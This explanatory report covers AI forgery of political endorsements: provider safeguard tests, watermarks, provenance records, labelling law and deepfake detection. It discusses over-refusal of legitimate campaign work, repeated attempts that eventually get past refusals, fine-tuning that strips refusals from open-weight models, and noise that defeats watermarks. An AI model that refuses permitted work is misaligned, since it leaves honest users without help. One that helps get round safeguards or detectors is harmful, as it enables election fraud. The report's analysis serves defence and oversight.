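Longer conversations were harder. In simulated attempts to run influence operations, in which the user worked towards the goal in steps, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 managed 94%. A persistent forger can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

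1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

Real attempts are not independent, because the same weakness may work every time or never, and monitoring might get the account closed before the tenth attempt. Even so, a low failure rate per conversation offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. Anthropic says it adds monitoring and further instructions once a model is in use, which should help.

The company also tested whether models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half without them. The refusals therefore came from the safeguards and training rather than a lack of ability.

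The gap between the outside tests' results and the company's own could be because the products differ, because the outside tests are older, or because a provider knows what its safeguards are meant to catch. More independent testing would help show which of these matter, but providers restrict it. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic forbids bypassing its safeguards without prior authorisation, and SpaceXSI forbids it for anyone who is outside an official testing team or lacks written consent. These rules have a sensible purpose, since a malicious user could otherwise claim to be an auditor, but as written they also let a company suspend researchers who publish embarrassing failure rates. A standing exemption for auditors who register in advance and report their methods privately would be better.

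### Refusing too much

A system that declined every request containing a real name would prevent many forgeries but be useless to speechwriters, satirists, novelists and journalists. Anthropic's paired test is valuable because it also counts wrongful refusals as failures. Its legitimate requests included campaign content, so Opus 4.7 could not have scored 100% by declining everything political. The result provides little evidence about borderline cases such as parody of a candidate, where a cautious model is most likely to make mistakes.

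OpenAI knowingly restricts some legitimate campaign work. It says its campaign limits give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". A small campaign loses help with an honest email to supporters, while a rival with a large staff can write its own. The limit on scale prevents some mass forgery, but requiring evidence of consent for each named endorser would target forgeries more precisely and still allow the honest email.

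Blocklists can similarly prevent the people they protect from using the technology themselves. ElevenLabs designed its list to reject politicians' voices, but the company also helped rebuild Wexton's with her approval. Public figures who lose their speech need a way around the block, such as having staff confirm their identity directly.

### Models that anyone can run

All these controls depend on the provider running the system. When a developer releases an open-weight model, it publishes the model's parameters, so users can run the model on their own computers without an account that the developer could ban. They can leave out any filter, and further training can remove most of the model's tendency to refuse. Meta's licence for Llama 4 still forbids impersonation, and Meta gives an email address for reporting violations. But somebody has to notice the misuse and trace it to that model before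 a report can help.

Forgers refused by one provider have an incentive to switch to another model. The Verge reported that the super PAC behind the Phillips chatbot planned to try again with an open-source alternative after OpenAI removed the chatbot's developer. Switching is even easier for voice cloning, since a capable model can fit on an ordinary laptop.

This weakens the case for strict refusals of harmless-looking text, because they obstruct honest users while a determined forger uses another tool. Refusals still have some use, because many forgers are neither determined nor technically skilled and prefer a website that works at once. The magician who made the Biden recording used a commercial service, and a blocklist that recognised the president's voice would at least have made him look for another tool.

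## What can provenance records and watermarks prove?

A provider that agrees to make a file can still help people trace it by adding a provenance record or a watermark. A provenance record is signed data attached to the file that states its origin and edits. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture, sound or text itself. Both can link a file to the tool or organisation that made it, but they cannot show that the person depicted consented, which usually determines whether an endorsement is false.

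### How a Content Credentials record works

The main standard for provenance records is Content Credentials, developed by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The group issued version 2.3 of the specification in January (C2PA, 2026).

A camera or program that supports the standard first writes a record of what made the file, when, and with what edits. It then computes a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits calculated from the file's contents, excluding the part that holds the record. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so adding the hash to the record ties the record to that exact file.

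Next, the program signs the description with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but cannot use that key to produce a new signature. A certificate from a recognised authority states whose key it is. Software on the viewer's side then checks that

H(f) = h and Verify(k, d, s) = true

where f is the file as it arrived, h is the hash in the description d, s is the signature and k is the public key. If somebody has replaced the senator's face, the first check fails. If they also rewrite the description to fit the new face, the second check fails, because they don't have the private key.

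The software also checks the certificate. According to the technical site imgkey, the specification leaves the choice of trusted signers to a separate list of certificate authorities. Without such a list, a forger could issue a certificate in a broadcaster's name and use it to sign a fake.

A valid record proves that a particular signer made the description and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the description is true. A campaign with a valid certificate could leave out an AI edit, and a camera could correctly sign its own recording of a screen playing a deepfake. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that the system is "not a cure-all for misinformation" and presents it as a complement to fact-checking and forensic analysis.

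### One campaign video, from camera to viewer

Suppose a senator records a genuine endorsement of a housing measure. If the camera supports Content Credentials, it signs the footage. An editor then trims the clip and adds captions. These edits change the file's hash, so the editing program has to write and sign a new record that refers back to the camera's. If the program doesn't support the standard, the chain of records ends before the video is published.

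The editor might next send the clip to a colleague through a messaging app that compresses it, which can strip its provenance record. Uploading the clip can also remove the record, because platforms usually re-encode video. imgkey reports that in mid-2026 LinkedIn and TikTok kept records on most upload routes, X removed them by default, and Meta's practice varied by service.

Viewers may not see a provenance record even if it survives. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped develop the standard, told Indicator, which investigates digital deception, that platforms sometimes use the data internally without displaying it. If a supporter films the clip off a screen and reposts it, the new file has no record.

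In case a video loses its provenance record, the publisher can store a copy of the record in an online registry and add a watermark to the video or compute its fingerprint. The fingerprint, unlike a hash, changes little when someone compresses the file. Software that finds a stripped copy can use the watermark or fingerprint to look up the original record. Because the fingerprint tolerates small changes, a copy with one altered sentence might also match, and the viewer would then have to compare it with the original.

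A senator's real endorsement may well reach voters without a provenance record even if nobody has acted in bad faith, so a missing record is not evidence of forgery.

### Watermarks

Google's watermark, SynthID, marks the content itself, so it doesn't depend on metadata, the descriptive data stored with a file. An exact copy of a file keeps its watermark. Deleting the metadata also leaves the watermark in place, and Mondaq says this is why the European Union's code of practice asks for both watermarks and metadata.

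Compression, cropping and filters damage a watermark gradually. As a simplified example (SynthID's own design is different), suppose a tool hides 100 yes-or-no marks in a picture, and its detector reports a watermark if at least 75 match the expected pattern. An ordinary photograph would match about half by luck, and the chance of a false alarm is

P(X ≥ 75 | n = 100, p = 0.5) ≈ 0.0000003

If compression flips a tenth of the watermark's 100 marks, about 90 still match and the detector finds the watermark easily. If an attacker adds faint noise that has a 30% chance of flipping each mark, about 70 match on average, and the detector finds the watermark only about one time in six. The picture may look the same in both cases. Because this detector rarely flags an unmarked photograph but can easily miss a damaged watermark, a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one.

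In August 2026 Indicator looked for detection tools from thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. This suggests that a motivated forger can often get past the detectors the public can use. Because the result is a count of companies, it doesn't show what share of watermarks survives a particular crop or level of compression.

A positive watermark result can also mislead. If someone uses an AI editor to change only the sky in a genuine photograph, the output may carry the editor's watermark. A politician embarrassed by the photograph could then cite the detector's result to claim that the whole picture is fake.

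### The picture Governor Abbott posted

On 9 June 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott posted an image that appeared to show a female version of James Talarico. According to Tuquero, Google's chatbot Gemini classified at least most of the picture as made or altered by Google's AI.

It is unclear whether Gemini read a watermark, because Tuquero's article mentions neither SynthID nor any other basis for the finding. A watermark is the most likely explanation because Gemini named Google specifically, and odd skin or lighting alone would give little reason to pick one company over another. A provenance record could also have named Google, but only if it had survived the upload. Gemini could also have been guessing, since chatbots can give confident answers without good grounds. A saved result from a dedicated SynthID detector would have settled the question.

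Even a confirmed watermark would identify only the company whose tool somebody used. It wouldn't show whether Abbott's staff made the image or found it online, which parts came from a real photograph, or whether Talarico had agreed to it. Everyone could work out the last of these from the context, but context helps much less with a friendly endorsement by somebody who might plausibly have given one.

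### Consent, quotations and letters

A watermark or provenance record, like a disclaimer, could be identical on the AI voice Bobby Rush approved and on a forgery made with the same tool.

An optional addition to Content Credentials comes closer to recording consent. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* describes a separate signature that lets a named person or organisation state their relationship to a file. A senator could use it to confirm that she recorded an endorsement and stands by it. This would be good evidence of consent if nobody else controlled the key. It would be much less useful for identifying fakes unless she signed every statement and voters knew to expect the signature.

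Provenance records and watermarks mostly don't cover typed text. A PDF press release can carry a signed record, but a quotation copied from it into a post loses that record. Some AI providers are starting to watermark text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's writing.

A common way to do this is for the model to favour certain words slightly, following a secret pattern, so that a detector can count them. Suppose ordinary text uses the favoured words half the time and marked text uses them 60% of the time. If the detector requires a count four standard deviations above chance, the typical length it needs, n, solves

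(0.6 − 0.5) × √n ÷ 0.5 = 4

which gives 400 words. A fabricated quotation of 15 words is far too short. A longer letter might be detectable, and retyping it wouldn't help the forger, because the pattern is in the choice of words. Rewording it would.

Even a detected watermark would not tell a regulator whether the person named had sent the letter.

### How often platforms label AI content

Most people will never run a detector, so they depend on platforms to read the marks and display a label. Indicator has audited this labelling twice. In October 2025 it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

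The March 2026 audit used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | roughly 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

These rates show how little a missing label means. Suppose a viewer thinks there is an even chance that a clip is AI-made, and that the platform never labels genuine footage by mistake. If the platform labels a share m of AI content, the chance that an unlabelled clip is AI-made is

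(1 − m) ÷ (2 − m)

If a viewer starts out thinking a post is 50% likely to be AI-made, the absence of a label lowers that to about 25% on LinkedIn, which is modestly reassuring, but only to 46% on Instagram. Both figures are too low for forgeries, because Indicator used well-known companies' tools in its test, and a forger can choose a tool that adds no marks.

Much of the failure seems to come from how companies apply the technology. IPTC, a standards body for news publishers, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the content from OpenAI's models in the March audit. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site. The result also depended on the device used for the upload, which viewers could not be expected to know.

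YouTube's figure may be out of date. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* describes a change in May under which YouTube adds labels even if the uploader discloses nothing. The labels don't reduce how often YouTube recommends a video or stop the uploader from earning money from it.

### YouTube's search for faces

YouTube also has a tool that searches new uploads for AI-generated faces that match people who have enrolled. Unlike provenance records and watermarks, it lets the person depicted judge the content. According to Net Influencer's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Government Officials, Journalists, and Political Candidates*, people enrol with a video selfie and a government photo ID, and approval can take up to five days. They can then review matches on a dashboard and ask YouTube to remove a video.

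YouTube launched its likeness detection tool in 2025 for creators in its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists. In April it extended the tool to celebrities and their agencies, whether or not they had a YouTube channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). Since 16 May anyone aged 18 or over has been eligible. This improves on protections reserved for the famous, because private individuals can now enrol on the same terms as public figures.

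A likeness match doesn't guarantee that YouTube will remove a video. YouTube said in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that it would assess each request under its privacy rules and continue to protect parody and satire, including of world leaders. That seems right, since otherwise politicians could use the tool to remove jokes about themselves. But reviewing each request means that a candidate who finds a fake two days before an election may still be waiting for a decision when the polls close.

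When YouTube opened the tool to all adults, it matched only faces, with voice matching expected later in 2026. A face search would miss a cloned voice played over a landscape photograph. The tool also searches only YouTube, so it would not have helped David Taylor-Robinson, the Liverpool professor who was impersonated giving menopause advice on TikTok.

YouTube describes use of its likeness detection tool so far as "very small". eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* uses the phrase for the number of removals, while TechYes' *Youtube likeness detection ai deepfake expansion all adults* uses it for the number of removal requests. Few requests could mean that enrolled people find little to object to, but few removals could also mean that YouTube rejects requests. Publishing both numbers would show whether it does.

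### What European law requires

Until August 2026, companies mostly marked AI content because they had promised to. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires it. Providers must mark their systems' images, video, audio and text as AI-made in a way that software can detect. Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, must visibly label deepfakes.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties as requiring deployers to use a label that people can notice without special tools, so a hidden watermark doesn't count. A notice that viewers can easily overlook doesn't count either, and a label at the beginning is not enough if people are likely to start watching partway through.

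The faint "AI GENERATED" text on the Republican advertisement about Talarico would probably fail this test. That advertisement came out in March, before the duty began, but some of the autumn's attack ads came out after. The Commission thinks a foreign deployer can fall under the Act by posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet. A European regulator seems very unlikely to pursue a Texas campaign, though the wording could allow it.

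Evidently satirical work still needs a disclosure, but the disclosure shouldn't spoil the work. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly and excludes anything whose nature might be unclear to the audience. Private individuals acting non-professionally have no duty to label content, and neither do platforms that only host other people's content. The Commission encourages these platforms to preserve marks, and separate EU rules can require the largest platforms to reduce the risks.

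The rule for text is weaker. Deployers must label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A press office that checked and published an AI-written quotation could therefore leave off the label. This exception is reasonable for honest publishers because the review must include fact-checking, which would catch an invented quotation if done properly. Private correspondence doesn't count as published, so a forged letter to a regulator would usually need no label.

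None of these duties depends on consent, so a deployer would have to label an approved replica and a forged one in the same way. The Commission notes that labelling a deepfake doesn't make it lawful, and that rules on personal data and on the use of someone's image or voice still apply.

Breaking Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

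### The code of practice

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way to comply. According to IPTC's summary of the main measures, providers that sign the code agree to attach digitally signed metadata, add an imperceptible watermark and give the public a free way to check content. They also agree not to deliberately strip existing marks from material that users feed into their systems. IPTC points out that Content Credentials is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata, though the code doesn't name it.

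A fact-checker with a suspicious video currently has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories to the code must connect their detectors by 2 February 2027, or add a public signal that shows which detector to use. This should help a local newspaper more than improving any single watermark would.

According to the law firm Bristows, the code generally requires signatories to combine several marking techniques, but not for free-form text. The code's most demanding technical rules therefore don't cover false attributions in text, which are the easiest kind to produce.

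By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, 103 of them for the provider section, according to the European Commission. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list did not include xAI, which developed Grok, or the voice company ElevenLabs. A company can comply with the law without signing, but must then show regulators how.

### California's law and the dates in force

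California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of image, video and audio systems with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden marks in the systems' output and offer a free detection tool. The Act doesn't cover text. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that an amendment moved the date to 2 August and added duties for large platforms.

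The European Union also changed its timetable with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, which gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market before 2 August. The extension, which never applied to the labelling of deepfakes, has now ended, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on the day.

| Date | Place | Who must act | Duty |
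|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers of new AI systems | Machine-readable marks and a means of detection |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Professional users of AI | Visible labels on deepfakes and some public-interest text |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Providers with over a million monthly users | Hidden marks and a free detection tool |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Providers of systems on the market before August | Machine-readable marks and a means of detection |
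| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Show users the provenance data in a file |
| 2 February 2027 | EU | Providers that signed the code | Connected detection |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras and phones | Offer to record provenance data at capture |

The California requirement that takes effect in January may be most useful for showing that the senator's genuine video is real. Large platforms will have to let users inspect a file's provenance data and, as far as is technically feasible, must not knowingly strip it. X removes these records by default, which would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Preserving records does not hinder a forger who never attached one.

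## How well can people and software spot a fake?

When a clip has no watermark or provenance record, viewers and fact-checkers have to judge the content itself. People and detection software usually do better than guessing, but neither is reliable enough to settle whether a disputed endorsement is real.

### Cloned voices

A recording can sound exactly like a particular person even though no human spoke it. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) therefore tested listeners separately on who was speaking and whether the voice was real. They cloned the voices of 220 US residents with a service from ElevenLabs, whose technology also produced the fake Biden robocall.

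In the identity test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker, and 11% for real clips of two people who sounded alike.

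Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones.

Recognising a senator's voice is therefore weak evidence that she said the words. But the clips averaged only about five seconds, and listeners did better on longer ones. The Biden call lasted 40 seconds. The voices also belonged to strangers, and people may be better at judging a politician they have heard for years. Even so, *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites an experiment with political speeches in which participants identified synthetic speech only about 72% of the time. In many studies of voice clones, accuracy was between 60% and 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based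 Deepfakes?* (2026).

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a larger test, run as an online game, in which 1,768 players judged real recordings and fakes from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a similar 2021 study, but recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to spot, and players caught 61.3% of them.

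Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all speech. That is plausible, but at least one of their collections of real recordings appeared after the 2021 study, so the newer recordings may have been harder to recognise as real.

Practice seemed to help a little. Players learned the right answer after each clip, and accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15 rounds, though weaker players may have given up sooner. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

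Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on cloned voices and photographs of faces. Participants were right about 65.5% of the faces but only 54.0% of the voices, and skill at one did not reliably predict skill at the other. Their confidence partly reflected their accuracy with faces, but not with voices. People who said they listened for breathing between words did slightly better. Those who relied on inflection were more likely to call a voice real but were no more accurate.

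### Faces and video

Videos from recent generators are about as hard to spot. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips of landscapes, historical scenes and film scenes. Viewers were right 60% of the time overall, but spotted only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from written descriptions.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used material that more closely resembles false attribution, namely silent five-second clips of one person addressing a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Seven recent generators produced the fakes, and an estimated 118 student volunteers judged them.

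In each of these tests, someone guessing at random would be right about half of the real items and half of the fakes.

| Researchers | People | What they judged | Right on real items | Right on fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Cloned voices | 67.4% | 60.8% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Synthetic voices | 64.1% | 71.2% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | Cloned voices | 56.5% | 51.4% |
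| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | Photographs of faces | 73.6% | 57.3% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Silent scenes | 64% | 57% |
| Shykula and colleagues | about 118 | Silent clips of speakers | 76.0% | 52.6% |

Viewers in a study by Shykula and colleagues were more than twice as likely to suspect a fake clip as a real one, calling 52.6% of the fake clips fake but only 24.0% of the real ones. The researchers describe 52.6% as near chance, which understates how well the viewers could tell the two apart.

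They did much worse when the generator started from a frame of real footage. They called 25.2% of the fakes from one such generator, LTX 2.3, fake, which was almost the same as the rate at which they called real clips fake, so they could not tell the two apart. A forger who wants a particular person's face will probably also start from a real picture.

Sound may help viewers spot fakes. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) describes an in-person study in which 31 hearing participants correctly judged 88.0% of audiovisual clips. The fakes differed from those in the other tests, so sound may not explain the whole gap. In nearly all these tests, participants knew that some items were fake. People scrolling through a feed usually aren't looking for fakes, and Ivory and colleagues warn that these people may catch substantially fewer.

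### How detection software works

Most detectors are classifiers. Developers give a program many real and fake examples, and training adjusts its parameters until the fakes tend to score higher. The program first turns a clip into a list of numbers, much like the speaker embeddings in voice cloning. In a common design described by Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*, the score is

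s(x) = w · e(x) + b

where x is the clip, e(x) is the list of numbers, w gives each number a weight learned in training, and b is a constant. The detector flags the clip if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

These numbers can capture traces of a generator that people don't notice. Several detectors did fairly well on the LTX clips that viewers in Shykula and colleagues' study could not recognise as fake. But the traces differ between generators, so a detector may miss fakes from a tool it wasn't trained on.

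Another method checks whether the lip movements match the sound. Saying "b" or "p" closes the lips, so a "b" over an open mouth suggests that somebody replaced the words. Farid noticed a slight mismatch between sound and picture in the advertisement about James Talarico. The Texas Tribune found that the lips of the figure representing Angelia Orr in her opponent Kat Wall's ad didn't match the sound either. However, dubbing a video into another language also causes a mismatch, even when the translation is honest, and a generator that makes sound and picture together may avoid one.

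Analysts can also compare a clip with the habits of the person it appears to show. Software can learn from hours of genuine footage how a senator tends to pause, tilt her head or move her hands when speaking, then measure how far the disputed clip departs from that pattern. Comparing only the sound of the voice is much less useful, because cloning software is designed to match it. Comparing habits requires a lot of footage, so it suits a senator better than a local nurse. It could also wrongly flag a genuine clip if the senator was ill or reading from an unfamiliar script.

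### How researchers measure errors

A false positive is a real clip that the detector flags as fake, and a false negative is a fake clip that it labels as real. Raising the threshold for flagging a clip reduces false positives but lets more fakes through.

Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

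### From laboratory tests to fakes in circulation

Detectors do much better on laboratory test sets than on material from the internet. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Lee and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. Three freely available video detectors had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on the tests in their original publications, but 0.50 to 0.63 on this material. The AUCs of three audio detectors fell from at least 0.99 to between 0.43 and 0.58.

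Commercial tools did better. The best correctly classified 78% of the videos, 82% of the images and 89% of the audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the researchers could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed that it was. Background music also made audio detectors less accurate, which is a serious weakness for checking advertisements.

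*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test to the election cases. It tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and authentic material that people had called fake. The best academic detectors had AUCs of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. The commercial detector Hive had an AUC of 0.94 on images but only 0.78 on video, where its accuracy was 44.5%.

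The published percentages imply that 141 of the videos were fake. Hive caught 48 of them and wrongly flagged 3 of the 32 real ones. It missed most fakes at the threshold used, but the videos it flagged were usually fake. Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare detectors, because a tool that called every video fake would have been 81.5% accurate on this mostly fake set.

Newer generators have made fakes harder for software to detect. On Shykula and colleagues' clips, one detector had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, compared with 0.94 on an older test. The best of the nine detectors scored 0.70. Retraining it on fakes from one newer generator raised its AUC to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators. Outdated training examples therefore explain part of the failure, but retraining on fakes from two other generators brought little or no overall improvement.

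Cakiroglu and colleagues tested detectors in November 2026 on 10,800 AI-made clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real political clips. Published detectors had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They wrongly flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real clips as fake, although the target was 5%. The researchers' own detector had an AUC of 0.94 and caught 77.9% of the fakes with 5% false positives. Deliberately altering a clip can make any of these detectors less accurate. Because the politicians in the fake clips are invented, the test does not measure how well software spots an imitation of a known person.

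A forger may need to change only a few words of a genuine speech. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (2026), a study of political audio in Brazil, reports that one detector's success rate varied by 83.7 percentage points across partial edits and by 51.8 points between voice generators. When background noise was added, the detector missed 22.2% of the fakes it had caught without it.

Whether software beats people depends on the test. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for their players. But in *Is this real?*, people did better than an algorithm on deepfake videos, though they struggled with images.

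### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a platform scans a million clips, of which one in 1,000 is fake, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both real clips and fakes. It would flag 950 fakes and 49,950 real clips, so about 98% of the flagged clips would be real.

| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real |
|---|---|---|
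| 1,000 fakes | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 real clips | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The share of alarms that are correct is

950 ÷ (950 + 49,950) ≈ 1.9%

Real clips are so common that 5% of them far outnumber all the fakes. If the platform labelled every flagged clip a deepfake, about 98% of those labels would be wrong, and some politicians would gain an official-looking basis for denying things they really said.

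The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker. If half the clips readers send in are fake, 95% of its alarms will be correct.

The platform could also run a second detector on the flagged clips. If that detector was also right 95% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would flag about 903 fakes and 2,498 real clips, so about 27% of its alarms would be correct. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because detectors trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes.

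### Two scores of 99%

In January 2026 Senator John Cornyn posted the video that mocked his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog". According to The Texas Tribune, Hive and Google's chatbot Gemini both gave a 99% probability that AI had made it. The newspaper warned that such tools make errors, and pointed to other signs of AI in the video, including blurred signage, an oddly folded flag and unnatural movements.

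The matching figures measure different things. Hive is a trained detector, so it computes its score from the clip. Researchers can run it on thousands of clips already known to be real or fake to learn how often a score that high is wrong. The probability that this particular clip is fake also depends on how common fakes are among similar clips, so it may differ from the score.

A chatbot's "99%" may just be a typical way of sounding confident. As with the picture Governor Abbott posted, the answer alone does not show whether Gemini read a watermark. In Lin and colleagues' tests, an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 88.8% of images correctly, but its AUC was only 0.65, meaning its stated probabilities separated fakes from real pictures poorly. On video its AUC was 0.80, about the same as Hive's. A chatbot's opinion can be useful, but a result is not nearly certain just because a chatbot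 and a detector both put it at 99%.

Neither tool checks for consent. A good detector should flag the AI voice that Bobby Rush approved, but pass a human impersonator's recording and perhaps a genuine speech edited to reverse its meaning.

### Why AI-text detectors cannot settle authorship

Detectors of AI-written text look for statistical patterns such as unusually predictable wording. Like text watermarks, these patterns are hard to find in a short quotation or a reworded letter.

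Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not prove that a text was falsely attributed. It would flag a letter that a nurse wrote with a chatbot's help and signed herself, but not one that a forger wrote without AI and signed with her name.

Asking the people named is a better test, though only five of the 172 people contacted about the CiviClick emails replied.

### What fact-checkers do instead

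Fact-checkers often begin by looking for the original recording. The seven labellers in Chandra and colleagues' study used reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture, and searched for quotations and descriptions of the scene. They then compared suspicious clips with sources such as full-length videos. An original that shows the same gestures with different words is stronger evidence than a detector's score, because readers can see what the forger changed.

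The Texas Tribune noticed that the fake Angelia Orr's clothes and surroundings closely resembled those in an interview the real Orr had given four years earlier. The fake's teeth were a different shape. Readers can similarly check an advertisement's purported quotations by finding the written source, as Dale did with Talarico's posts.

Trained people who can do this research seem fairly consistent. When a second labeller checked 243 of the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the two labellers disagreed about 6.6% of them, and one said "real" and the other "fake" for only 2.1%. Chandra and colleagues infer that human analysts can reach at least 90% accuracy. But two labellers can make the same mistake, and the researchers left out items they could not resolve, so accuracy across all suspicious clips would probably be lower.

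A cloned phone call or a wholly generated video may have no original to find. Fact-checkers can still check who posted it first, whether the supposed event took place and whether anyone else was there. They can also ask the person named whether they consented. If a nurse denies endorsing a ballot measure, the campaign has no good reason to keep using her name, whatever the recording seems to show. A politician's denial of a damaging confession is weaker evidence, because someone who had really confessed would deny it too.

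These checks can take hours or days, while a detector may need only seconds, so a newsroom can reasonably use detectors to decide which clips to investigate first. Angie Holan of the International Fact-Checking Network suggests that readers who see an unchecked clip ask where it came from, whether an official campaign source published it and whether any news organisation has verified it.

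## What do election rules forbid?

A political ad can be fake and still be legal. US federal law has no rule specifically for AI-made political ads, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (June 2026). Federal agencies have relied on older laws about campaign impersonation and automated phone calls. More than 30 states have passed their own laws, but courts have blocked or struck down several.

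### Pretending to speak for another campaign

The Federal Election Campaign Act bans fraudulent misrepresentation in two situations. A candidate for federal office, or the candidate's agent, may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. Nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

In July 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the Act, for a rule confirming that the ban covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The commission received more than 2,000 comments and decided in September 2024 not to write one, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* reports that the vote against a new rule was 3–1, with two abstentions.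 The commissioners then voted 5–1 for an interpretive rule, which states how they read the existing law.

That statement, reproduced in AGORA's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority*, calls the law "technology neutral", so the law covers an AI video just as it covers a forged signature. The statement adds no new prohibition and does not bind the commission or anyone else. Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard called it "an important and bipartisan step" in *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, had criticized the draft in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, accusing the FEC of preparing "to punt on a simple request".

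Weissman's criticism seems fair, because the commission left the hardest question open. It wrote that a violation depends on whether someone fraudulently claims to be acting for another campaign. A committee that puts its own name on a deepfake of an opponent can reply that it never claimed to be the opponent's campaign, even if it made up his words. The Republican Senate committee could say this about its ad with the fake James Talarico. The case would be stronger against a candidate who released such a clip anonymously and let people think the opponent's campaign had made it.

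The Act also does little to stop fake endorsements. It protects candidates, parties and the people who work for them, so it would not cover a forged endorsement from a nurse or a film star. The New York committee that used Brad Cohen's likeness without his campaign's knowledge would fall under the second ban only if it had used the ads to ask for donations.

### AI voices on the phone and on television

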